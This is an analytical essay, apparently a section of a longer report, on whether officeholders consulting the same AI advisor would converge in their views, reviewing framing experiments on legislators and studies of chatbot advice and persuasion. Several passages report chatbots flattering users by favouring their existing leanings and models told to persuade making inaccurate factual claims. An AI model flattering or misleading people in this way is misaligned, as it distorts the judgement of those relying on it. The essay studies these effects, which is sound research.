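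Frames moved citizens' attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations and their behaviour by 0.11. When people also met a competing frame that stressed opposing considerations, the effect on attitudes fell to 0.18. If exactly half of a legislature supported a bill and opinions followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.41 would raise support to 66%, and a shift of 0.18 would raise it to 57%. If only 20% supported the bill at the start, even the larger shift would raise support only to 33%.

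It is hard to say whether 0.11 or 0.41 better suits a legislator's vote. Citizens who change their minds often do nothing about it because acting takes effort, but a legislator has to vote anyway, which is a reason to expect a figure above 0.11. Legislators also answer to party leaders, which is a reason to expect it to be below 0.41.

### The disease problem in three parliaments

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave decision tasks to sitting members of parliament (MPs) in Belgium, Canada and Israel. In 2014, 154 MPs answered Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, choosing between a cautious programme and a gamble whose outcomes were described either as people who would be "saved" or as people who would "die". The researchers also gave the problem to 1,557 citizens. The *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"* give the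 estimated share who chose the gamble.

| | "Saved" wording | "Die" wording | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MPs (154) | 41% | 80% | 39 points |
| All citizens (1,557) | 36% | 71% | 35 points |
| Canadian MPs (43) | 34% | 79% | 45 points |
| Canadian citizens (515) | 37% | 72% | 35 points |
| Israeli MPs (29) | 53% | 69% | 16 points |
| Israeli citizens (505) | 39% | 66% | 27 points |

A conference version of the study, covered in Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* (2014), already included the comparison with 515 Canadian citizens. In it, the team reported a larger effect among Canadian MPs than among Canadian citizens and wrote that politicians "remain just as human as those who elect them". With only 43 Canadian MPs, though, the larger effect could easily be due to chance. The true share choosing the gamble after the "saved" wording could be anywhere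 from 16% to 57%. Among the 29 Israeli MPs, the wording had no statistically significant effect. The pooled figures support the more modest conclusion that MPs are about as easily swayed by the wording as the people who elect them.

Under a standard conversion, the MPs' shift is a *d* of about 0.95 and the citizens' is about 0.80. Both are around twice the average that Amsalem and Zoizner found for attitudes, which suggests that the disease problem produces unusually strong effects. The MPs' result therefore doesn't show that officials are twice as easy to frame as the public.

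The problem also leaves out much of what guides a real vote, since the MPs' own constituents were not at risk and neither programme belonged to a party. When Druckman put party labels on the same two programmes, the wording affected his students' choices much less, and MPs have stronger party ties than students do. The Canadian sample also underrepresented Conservatives, who held 54% of the seats in the House of Commons but made up 33% of the MPs who took part in that round.

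### From average shifts to agreement

Sheffer and colleagues did not test whether shared wording makes MPs agree more often, but their averages allow the same rough calculation as Tversky and Kahneman's figures, assuming that two MPs choose independently.

| What the two MPs read | Chance they make the same choice | Chance both choose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| One reads "saved", the other "die" | 45% | 33% |
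| Both read "saved" | 52% | 17% |
| Both read "die" | 68% | 64% |

Showing all MPs the "die" wording helps them agree a good deal, because it pushes most of them to the same side, while the "saved" wording hardly helps because it splits them almost evenly. The effect of a shared frame on agreement therefore depends on how evenly it leaves opinion split, as well as on how far it moves opinion.

If the gamble needs both MPs' consent, which wording they see matters more than whether they see the same one. Both would approve it 64% of the time after one description and 17% of the time after the other. This calculation treats the pair as random members of parliament, but two MPs from rival parties might differ more from the start.

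### Which option counts as the status quo

Another task, given to 377 MPs in 2015, comes closer to testing whether a shared frame aligns people with opposing views. The MPs chose between two economic plans, one promising 3% growth with a 3% budget deficit and the other 5% growth with a 5% deficit. Sheffer and colleagues varied which plan they presented as the status quo.

Labeling the 3% plan as the status quo, instead of the 5% plan, raised MPs' support for the 3% plan from 34% to 69%. Among citizens, the label raised support for it from 40% to 68%.

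The supporting materials also divide the MPs by whether they were more or less favourable to government intervention in the economy.

| Share choosing the 3% plan | When it is the status quo | When the 5% plan is the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| MPs more favourable to intervention | 67% | 35% |
| MPs less favourable to intervention | 72% | 34% |

Changing which plan was labeled the status quo moved the first camp by 32 points and the second by 39. Under the same label, the two camps differed by only 6 points in one version and 1 in the other. The MPs therefore followed the label much more than their economic views. But Sheffer and colleagues had no version in which neither plan was the status quo, so we can't tell how far apart the camps would have been without a label. The two plans may not have touched on what the camps disagree about.

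MPs normally know current policy and facts such as last year's deficit, but the baseline for judging a proposal is sometimes open to argument. When a temporary tax cut is about to expire, a briefing can treat the lower rate as the status quo, so that letting the cut lapse looks like a tax rise, or treat the expiry as the status quo, so that renewing the cut looks like new spending. If every office asks the same AI advisor, they may all start from the same baseline.

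A separate task concerned sunk costs, or money already spent that cannot be recovered. The government had put $500 million into small business loans and expected to get it all back, but only $450 million had come back in one version and $300 million in the other. The department running the programme wanted another $100 million and forecast that this would recover everything. Of 382 MPs, 84% voted to continue, compared with 71% of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that politicians are more likely than citizens to escalate a commitment that has gone badly.

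A simpler explanation is that MPs may have trusted the department's official forecast more than citizens did. If the forecast was right, spending $100 million would bring back $150 million or $300 million, so anyone who believed it had good reason to vote yes whatever had happened before. The size of the earlier loss made no significant difference to MPs' votes, which fits this explanation. If it is correct, the task measures beliefs more than framing.

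Some cues had little effect. In one task, MPs chose between $10 million for a community centre within six months and a larger sum after two years. On average, they needed at least $14.0 million to wait, or $14.65 million when the task mentioned an election, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Answering for the choice

Danish councillors who had to defend an answer relied more heavily on their existing opinions. Public scrutiny might affect framing too, and some of the tasks in the three parliaments partly tested this by making MPs more accountable for their choice. In one version of the small-business task, the vote came a month before an election and reporters were asking for an answer. With that pressure, 81% of MPs supported the extra money, compared with 86% without it. In the disease problem, 54% chose the gamble with more accountability and 60% with less. Neither difference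 was statistically significant.

Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave a modified disease problem to 440 local politicians across the United States. Describing the options as gains or as losses again changed how much risk the politicians would take, so the main result holds for a larger group of officials in a fourth country. This time, reminding politicians that the decision was public and could matter at an election also led them to take more risk, but only if they wanted to run again.

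Belgian MPs had moved the other way, choosing the gamble less often when they were more accountable (45% against 65%), though that result was only marginally significant. The effect of scrutiny on risk-taking is therefore unsettled. Still, the American result shows that two officials who read the same words in the same circumstances can respond differently because one of them has a career to protect. This supports the view that different goals keep officeholders from making the same choices. That safeguard is weaker where nearly everyone in a chamber plans to run again, since the reminder would push most of them in one direction.

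### Stories and statistics

Briefing writers must decide how much space to give one person's experience and how much to give overall figures. Cruz (2025), in *The Influence of Episodic Information on Political Elites*, tested how this choice affects elected officials in Chile. About 300 officials, a little over a tenth of those invited, answered an emailed survey, and 93% of the respondents held local office.

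Each official read a few lines about a local public hospital. In one version, a patient called Jorge said that the staff had treated him poorly and that he would never go back, while the hospital reported that about 1% of users complained. In the other, Jorge was delighted, but about 20% of users complained. Officials then rated the hospital from 1 to 10. The average rating was 4.3 among those who read the bad story and 6.8 among those who read the good one, even though the hospital in the bad story had a far lower complaint rate. Cruz's regression results imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 points within each group, so the effect size (*d*) is about 1.

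Cruz's experiment shows that the story outweighed the figure, but it can't show that politicians ignored the statistics, as Cruz concludes, because the story and the figure changed together. The story may have moved ratings by 2.5 points and the figure by nothing, or the story by 4 points and the figure by 1.5 in the opposite direction. The story always came first, which might have contributed to its larger effect. The versions also differ in their facts and not only in emphasis, so the experiment tests which kind of information officials weigh more heavily, not the effect of wording alone.

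A sample of 1,325 Chilean citizens did the same exercise. After the good story their ratings did not differ significantly from the officials'. After the bad story citizens gave the hospital 4.8 and officials 4.3, so the officials were, if anything, slightly more affected. Cruz had not planned this comparison in advance and treats it as exploratory.

In a second experiment, officials read about the tax service at the start of the survey and later wrote what they remembered. Those who had read about one man's bad experience scored 0.79 out of 2 for accuracy, and those who had read the share of users who complained scored 0.59. A third experiment asked officials to choose between a headline about wildfires and one about drought. Most picked the drought headline, and it made no significant difference whether a headline told a personal story or described the general situation.

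Cruz warns that effects measured immediately after reading may be larger than those in real work, where officials have time and staff to help them weigh information. The effects of stories may last longer than those of statistics, however. Cruz cites research on ordinary people in which a statistic's effect on beliefs shrank by 73% within a day, while a story's shrank by only 32%. An official who votes the day after reading a briefing may therefore retain more of the effect of a patient's story than of a percentage.

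Today officials mostly hear different stories, from constituents, friends and colleagues. Cruz worries that these stories mislead, because the people with access to politicians are better off and better connected than most voters. But a mayor and a senator who know different people are likely to be misled in different directions. If both ask the same chatbot for an example of how hospitals are doing and it gives them the same case, they will share any mistake it leads to.

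### When the same frame attracts one side

A frame can change an official's judgement only if the official reads the document. To test how presentation affects willingness to read, researchers in a study covering Belgium, Canada and Israel showed party leaders, ministers and ordinary members short summaries and asked how likely they were to read the full information. Some summaries presented an issue as a conflict and others as a matter of consensus. The researchers also varied whether the conflict was political and whether the summary held politicians responsible for the problem.

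Politicians were more interested when the conflict was political and when the summary assigned responsibility to political actors. Presenting an issue as a conflict instead of a consensus attracted only members of opposition parties, while summaries of political conflict drew more attention from politicians in governing parties. These patterns largely held across issues and across the three countries.

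A shared advisor that describes a report in terms of conflict could therefore lead the opposition to read it and leave the government uninterested. The two sides would then know different things about the issue despite seeing the same summary, and their beliefs could move further apart. The experiment measured only what politicians said they would read, so it can't show whether they read it or what they concluded.

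### Opponents briefed by one source

In a legislative debate, people with opposing views try to supply competing frames. Among citizens, a frame had less than half as much effect when it was presented alongside a competing one. In an experiment Druckman published in 2004, which used problems like the disease one, framing effects shrank when people saw a competing frame or discussed the problem in a group whose members had read different versions. The effects shrank less when everyone in the group had read the same version.

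Suppose a majority leader and a minority leader ask the same model to brief them for a debate on the phone-records bill. If both briefings open with recent attacks and treat privacy as an afterthought, the leaders enter the debate like participants in a group that all read the same version. They can still disagree about the bill, but they will probably argue mostly about security, and other members will hear less about privacy than if the leaders had been briefed by different sources.

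Sycophancy could prevent this. If a model gives the majority leader the case for security and the minority leader the case for privacy, the debate will have competing frames. The frames in these experiments may also be more one-sided than a chatbot's, because researchers write them to differ sharply, while a chatbot's briefing on a disputed bill often mentions objections. For such a briefing, 0.18 is probably a better guide than 0.41.

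The same scale gives a rough idea of how much convergence to expect. Suppose two rivals stand 6 points apart on the housing bill, partly because each has always read briefings framed by their own side. If the difference in framing has an effect of *d* = 0.41 and the standard deviation is 2.5 points, giving both rivals the same frame would remove about 1 of the 6 points. Most of the disagreement would remain, although a point could matter to a legislator close to changing sides.

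These figures come from single sessions. Officials who use a chatbot for an hour every working day are exposed to its emphasis hundreds of times a year. Repetition might strengthen the effect, or officials might learn to recognise the pattern and discount it. Experiments that last a few minutes can't show which happens.

Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) conclude from a review of framing research that framing effects are powerful but not inevitable, because people can always reframe an issue for themselves or others. But someone has to think of doing so. On a prominent bill, party leaders, journalists and interest groups all have reasons to offer other frames, so an advisor's frame will be one of many. On a technical bill about fishing nets, the advisor's frame may be the only one either side sees, so the larger figure for frames without a competitor is the better guide.

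## What AI advice does to opinions and choices

The framing experiments on officials used text that researchers wrote. Experiments on AI advice have mostly studied members of the public, usually paid online survey takers. The public is a reasonable first guide to officeholders, since the wording of the disease problem changed MPs' answers about as much as citizens'. But officeholders usually hold firmer views on the issues they campaign on.

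In some of these experiments, people asked a chatbot for advice or discussed an issue with it, and the model had no instruction to favour a side. An aide who asks Claude about a farm bill is in this situation. In other experiments, researchers told the model to persuade people of a chosen position. These experiments show how far a model could sway people if its maker, or someone who had tampered with it, set it up to do so.

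### Ordinary advice on 30 decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest test of ordinary advice. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. Some had a right answer, such as working out a household's tax bill. Others depended on what the person wanted. In one, participants chose how much of $3 to give a stranger, knowing that the gift would double but had a 10% chance of being lost. In another, they rated their support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation.

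Participants first said which way they were leaning. For about a third of the decisions, they then made their final choice without advice. For the rest, they chatted for about three minutes with GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o. The suggested opening message described the decision and gave the participant's leaning. In half the chats, the researchers told the model to help participants feel confident in their leaning.

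Even without that instruction, the chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 points more likely to raise a consideration that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported that leaning. Yet people who had leaned opposite ways made more similar choices after talking to it. The table gives the results in standard deviations. "Higher" means, for example, giving the stranger more.

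| | Change among people leaning higher | Change among people leaning lower | Gap between their final choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | | | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups by about a fifth. The groups moved towards each other by nearly equal amounts, so opinion barely shifted in a common direction. The more sycophantic chatbot favoured the user's side by 59 points instead of 29, and the gap stayed about the same. If the same proportions held for two legislators 6 points apart on the housing bill, they would end up 4.7 points apart after ordinary advice and 5.8 after the more sycophantic kind.

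These results surprised specialists. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people who lean towards a small gift have probably overlooked some reasons for a large one. Even a one-sided answer may mention one of those reasons, and that reason will carry more weight because it is new to them.

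Part of the narrowing came from three yes-or-no decisions. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these with participants' confidence in their choices, the overall effect fell from 0.21 to 0.13. An advisor that made people more erratic would also narrow the gap on a yes-or-no question, because a group in which nearly everyone says yes can only move towards no. But erratic answers should have been less accurate, and the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a right answer.

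### Changed preferences or better-understood choices

The narrowing did not differ significantly between tasks with a right answer and tasks without one. Convergence is expected when there is a right answer, since two people who both learn to calculate a tax bill should get the same total. It is harder to explain on questions of preference, where people who want different things should still choose differently.

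One explanation is that the chatbot helped people understand the choice. Under the inflation policy, a household earning $40,000 would get $45,000, worth about $40,900 at the old prices, and would be slightly better off. A household earning $100,000 would get $105,000, worth about $95,500, and would be worse off. A household earning $50,000 would break even. People who have not done this calculation might support the policy because $5,000 sounds generous, or oppose it because inflation sounds bad. A chatbot that did the calculation for them could change their answers by correcting a belief, without changing their goals or how they weigh them.

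The chatbot could also have changed the weights. It might have mentioned that the stranger could need the money, and the participant might then have cared more about that. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices, certainty and guesses about what other people would choose, none of which directly measures weights.

Among people who had got a question about the task's rules wrong, the gap narrowed by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.19 among the rest. That is what we would expect if the advice cleared up misunderstandings, although the difference could be due to chance. Participants also became more certain of their choices on questions of preference, which Conlon and Schwardmann take as a sign of learning. But the more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty more and improved accuracy less, so greater certainty may only reflect reassurance. Participants' guesses about other people's choices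 also moved closer together, and some participants may have adopted what they now took to be the normal choice.

The difference matters for vetoes, because advice that moves weights could also remove disagreement that did not rest on any misunderstanding.

### Real donations

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants changed their choices after a short chat. However, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which advice had no detectable effect on how much people gave to charity. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The experiment involved 572 people, including the human advisors.

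| Advice | Average donation |
|---|---|
| From the AI model | £25.8 |
| From another person | £28.3 |
| None | £30.4 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Maier and colleagues found only weak to moderate evidence that advice had no effect, and their results are consistent with AI advice reducing donations by up to £10. Participants rated the AI advisor as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but this did not lead them to act on its advice.

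The two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Maier and colleagues compared average donations, which barely changed. Conlon and Schwardmann's averages barely changed either, because people leaning opposite ways moved in opposite directions. If generous participants had cut their donations and less generous ones had raised theirs by the same amount, the average donation would have stayed the same. The donation result is therefore evidence against a common shift in choices, but it is little evidence for or against convergence.

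Maier and colleagues also found that the model's advice depended heavily on whom it was talking to. When they asked it how it would split the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.7, almost the same as the £35.9 that human advisors suggested. In 87% of conversations the model affirmed what participants were doing, compared with 47% for human advisors. Many audits test a model's own opinions, which can therefore be a poor guide to the advice it will give an officeholder.

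### Talking over a policy

Policy proposals are closer to officeholders' work than lotteries and gifts are. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans rated, from 0 to 10, proposals on subjects such as taxes, voting rules, energy and chatbot design. Most then discussed their subject for about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The researchers encouraged them to treat the model as a discussion partner. A comparison group chatted about travel instead. Everyone then rated the proposals again, so the experiment measured policy positions but not the beliefs or weights behind them.

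Hewitt and colleagues compared the changes in opinion with those in four deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups and questions competing experts. On average, the chatbots moved opinion in much the same directions as the polls did, but only the polls brought participants' opinions closer together.

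| Change on a 0–10 scale | Deliberative polls | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation) | −0.13 | +0.10 to +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Participants shifted in the same direction but did not converge. The rise in spread after the chats was not significantly larger than in the travel group, so the safest reading is that the conversations left their differences about as large as before.

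The gap Conlon and Schwardmann measured may have narrowed because most of their tasks had little to do with party politics. They warn that sycophancy may have stronger effects when a topic is tied to people's identity. They also cite an experiment by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised issues, in which ordinary models had no effect on attitudes. The two teams also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people leaning opposite ways, and those averages can move closer together while individuals within each group become more varied.

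Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that sycophancy may explain why the chatbots did not narrow differences, since a model tells users what they want to hear more often than political opponents do. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) offers some support from a small experiment, in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that gave a balanced view, always disagreed with them or always agreed. Of those who used the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for the balanced one and 33% for the agreeable one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. If people on both sides shifted toward the view of a chatbot that contradicted them, their views would move closer together. But ordinary chatbots seldom contradict users, and outright challenges were rare in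 the donation experiment.

Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall differences between the effects of the six models in their experiment, although participants found some models much more accurate and enjoyable than others. This adds to the evidence that offices using different companies' chatbots may in effect share an advisor. But only about 40 people discussed each subject with each model, so the tests could have missed moderate differences.

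### Models told to persuade

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest persuasion experiments. UK adults held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models on 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers told each model which position to argue for and, in many cases, which strategy to use.

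A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted readers' opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted opinions by 9.0. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. An officeholder who consults a chatbot every day would have much less than a month between conversations for the effect to fade.

Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to recast the issue in terms of the listener's moral values worked less well than the simple instruction.

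These results suggest that a model persuades people more by changing their beliefs than by changing how much weight they give to different considerations. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured agreement with policies and did not measure beliefs or weights directly. Twenty-five facts that all support one side also keep the listener's attention on that side's considerations, so they may change weights as well.

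Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more convincing. David Rand, who worked on the study, suspects that a model pushed to supply more facts runs out of true ones.

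Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points, so a persuasive shared advisor would do nearly as well using the same arguments with every senator.

The average effects also give a rough idea of how a persuasive advisor changes differences of opinion. Models moved people by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who had disagreed at the start by 15.2. If half of the participants had disagreed, the other half must have moved by only 3.6 points, partly because people who already agree have little room left on the scale. The gap between the two halves would then shrink by 11.6 points. An advisor that argues for the same position with everyone would therefore both shift the average opinion and bring opinions closer together. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move people who disagreed by 26 points, and that 30% of its claims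 would be inaccurate.

### Persuading voters and dividing budgets

A companion study in *Nature* tested whether chatbots could change support for political candidates. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Waldron, 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points.

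This study measured support for candidates, which is closer to political loyalty than agreement with a policy is. In Berk's experiment, arguments about a wealth tax changed people's opinion of the tax but not of the parties. In this study, a chatbot argued directly for a candidate, and a few minutes of conversation changed people's support somewhat. The effect was small in the United States, where most voters already knew a great deal about both candidates.

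The chatbot persuaded voters more when it discussed policy instead of personality, and much less when the researchers stopped it from using facts. In all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. A shared advisor with this weakness would mislead right-leaning officeholders more than left-leaning ones when each asked it for the best case for their own side.

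Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. In their first experiment, with 12,988 Americans, chatbots that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate for college tuition raised support for the policy by 20 percentage points, while a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effect, at 22 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 19. Chen and colleagues also told chatbots to concentrate on facts, using the same instruction as Hackenburg and colleagues, but it made no difference overall. It slightly increased the effects of three models and cut GPT-4.1's from 17 points to 13.

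The budget task in *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) looks more like a legislator's work. Participants talked to a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or none, then gave their opinions on political topics and divided a government budget among four areas. The slanted models influenced these decisions, and controlling for participants' demographics did not significantly change the results. If every member of a budget committee consulted the same slanted model, it would push them all in the same direction.

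### When people distrust the advisor

President Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke" and has issued an order against such AI in the federal government. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether accusations of political bias weaken a model's influence. Each of their 2,144 American participants held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that trade deficits shrink national wealth or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1 and instructed to stay truthful, tried to change each participant's mind over three rounds of conversation.

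Among participants who received no warning about bias, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Another group first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, and saw a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement fell by 0.86 points, so the warning cut the effect by 28%. Among people who had held the belief strongly, 34% reversed their view without the warning and 22% with it. Those who read the warning wrote more and argued more with the chatbot.

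This experiment measured beliefs directly, and conversations moved them towards the economists' view with or without a warning. But if a warning reaches only one party, legislators who started with the same belief can end up with different ones. Suppose a Democratic and a Republican legislator both start at 3 on trade deficits, and only the Republican has heard that the model is biased against Republicans. After talking to the same chatbot, the Democrat would be at 1.8 and the Republican at about 2.1.

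The warning also reduced participants' support for politicians using AI to gather information on policy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Voters' distrust could therefore discourage officeholders from relying on a chatbot or admitting that they do.

Conversations with a chatbot can also change what people think of their political opponents. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), people talked briefly with a chatbot that the researchers presented as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue they had chosen. When the chatbot defied expectations, as when a supposed opponent agreed with them, participants became less hostile towards the other party and saw the two parties as less divided. Their own positions on the issue did not change substantially. Officeholders who responded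 this way might bargain more readily with the other side while still wanting different policies.

### Writing with an assistant

Officeholders also draft with chatbots, which can introduce ideas the officeholders didn't ask for. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined essays that people wrote while an AI model suggested text. Topics the model suggested were much more likely to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The suggestions evidently gave people ideas that they then put into their own words.

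The essay evidence comes closest to measuring which considerations and options people notice. If two rival offices draft their statements on the phone-records bill with the same assistant, both may discuss the cost to telephone companies, though neither legislator had thought of it. The legislators could still take opposite positions on the bill. The essays show what people wrote about, not whether they cared more about a topic afterwards.

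An AI assistant can also make the differences between writers look larger than they are. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that readers thought people who wrote with AI were more opinionated and more competent, and found their writing more persuasive. The writers did not want AI to distort their opinions or make them seem more extreme, but they accepted distorted text and passed up chances to correct it.

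A legislator who approves such a draft may publish a stronger position than their own. Colleagues would then overestimate how far apart they are, and the legislator might find it awkward to back away from the published position. In both cases the assistant affects how others see an officeholder's views, whether or not it changes the views themselves.

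## Whether constituencies and ambition keep officeholders apart

Most people in the advice experiments lost nothing by changing their minds, but an officeholder who moves away from supporters' views can lose the job. People who think checks and balances will survive a shared AI advisor rely heavily on that difference.

James Madison made the classic argument that ambition keeps officeholders apart in Federalist No. 51, one of the newspaper essays written in 1787 and 1788 to defend the proposed US Constitution. He doubted that written limits alone would stop one branch of government from taking over the others. He thought the members of each branch also needed a personal reason to resist, so he wanted to tie their interests to the powers of their office. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also wanted the two chambers of the legislature to be elected in different ways.

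In 1974 the political scientist David Mayhew described members of Congress as "single-minded seekers of reelection". If he was right, a chatbot's advice on tariffs should make little difference to what a senator from a farming state wants, because farmers can still vote against her, donors can fund a rival, and primary voters can choose another candidate.

This argument assumes that officeholders know what their voters want, that voters in different places keep wanting different things, and that voters punish officeholders who ignore them. An AI advisor could affect all three.

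### What officeholders think their voters want

Officeholders have the goal of being re-elected, but their beliefs about what voters want are often mistaken. *Bias In Perceptions of Public Opinion Among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2017) reports a 2014 survey of about 1,800 US state legislators and candidates. Each estimated what share of their district agreed with several policies. The table compares their average estimates with actual opinion, measured by a national survey of 56,200 people.

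| Policy | Actual support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Letting police question anyone they suspect of being in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

Politicians could tell liberal districts from conservative ones, and their estimates rose and fell with real opinion. But on every issue they overestimated how conservative their voters were. A shared error like this can remove a disagreement on a particular bill. Suppose 62% of one district and 42% of another support a liberal bill, and each legislator votes with the perceived majority. If both underestimate support by 15 points, they think it is 47% and 27%, and both vote no, even though their estimates still differ by 20 points.

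Republican politicians accounted for much of the error, even when Broockman and Skovron compared them with Democrats from the same district. One likely cause is that politicians hear more from Republican citizens, who in 2008 were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office. Broockman and Skovron expected the error to change, and perhaps reverse, as other groups became more active.

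Congressional staff make similar mistakes about what their constituents want. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, surveyed 101 chiefs of staff, legislative directors and other senior aides in August 2016, about a tenth of those they invited. Ninety-one percent underestimated their constituents' support for gun background checks. Every Democratic aide underestimated support for repealing the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, while nearly every Republican aide overestimated that support.

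Some of today's disagreement therefore comes from mistakes about voters rather than differences between them. An advisor that gave every office accurate figures would narrow the disagreement over repeal. It would also show every legislator that a majority of their voters favour background checks, since Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues estimated support at 73% to 95% in every district. Legislators might then agree because their voters do, and that would not be a failure of checks and balances.

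House offices can't regularly commission representative polls of their districts, though, so a chatbot asked about one district will probably often find only national numbers. Suppose 40% of Representative Boyd's voters and 60% of Senator Ames's support the phone-records bill, and both know this. They then read in a chatbot's answer that 75% of Americans support it. If each moves a third of the way towards that figure, as the Brazilian officials did on average, Boyd's estimate rises to about 52% and Ames's to 65%. Boyd now thinks most of her voters want the bill, so her wish for re-election becomes a reason to vote for it.

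Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found little sign that congressional staff in close races judged their constituents' opinions more accurately. Staff who expected their boss to win by two points misjudged constituents' opinion on background checks by about 43 percentage points. Experience in Congress made no difference either.

Aides who supported a policy thought it more popular than aides who opposed it did, by 17 points for infrastructure spending and 36 points for background checks. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues attribute this to "egocentric bias", the habit of guessing other people's opinions from one's own, although some aides may have adopted what they took to be their voters' view. If the first explanation is right, a chatbot that persuades Boyd's aide to like the phone-records bill may also lead the aide to tell Boyd that her voters like it. Her voters' actual views would then influence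 her less, even if the chatbot had said nothing about them.

### Giving legislators polling data

In 2008 the governor of New Mexico put spending proposals, including a one-off tax rebate, to a special session of the legislature. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, polled 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote as their constituents wanted. They had all received their results from the same source, but each saw results for a different district. A shared advisor that told officeholders what their own constituents wanted would likewise help to keep them apart wherever their districts differed.

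*Information Spillovers* (Coppock, 2014) reanalysed the experiment and estimated that its total effect was twice as large, because legislators seemed to pass the results on to like-minded colleagues. Coppock later found a coding error, and the corrected estimates give too little evidence to say that the information spread.

A larger experiment was much less encouraging. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 state legislators to a website showing opinion in their districts. Only 11% looked at it, and 2.3% did in a repeat of the experiment. Those who looked were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards.

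In the first round, described in Kalla's dissertation, the website covered eight prominent issues, including abortion, immigration and background checks. Some legislators could see opinion figures for their own district and others only for their region of the country. In a later survey, legislators who had seen district figures misjudged local opinion by an average of 17.5 points, compared with 15.8 for those who had seen regional figures and 17.9 for those who had seen none on the issue. Fewer than 60 legislators who had visited the site answered that survey, but the results make it unlikely that the district figures cut the error by more than about 6 points.

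The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. The New Mexico legislators were about to vote on an unfamiliar proposal, while those in Kalla and Porter's later study had probably made up their minds about abortion and guns years before. The later group also had to log in to a website, and about nine in ten never did. An AI tool built into an office's daily work could remove that step, but legislators might still not believe the figures.

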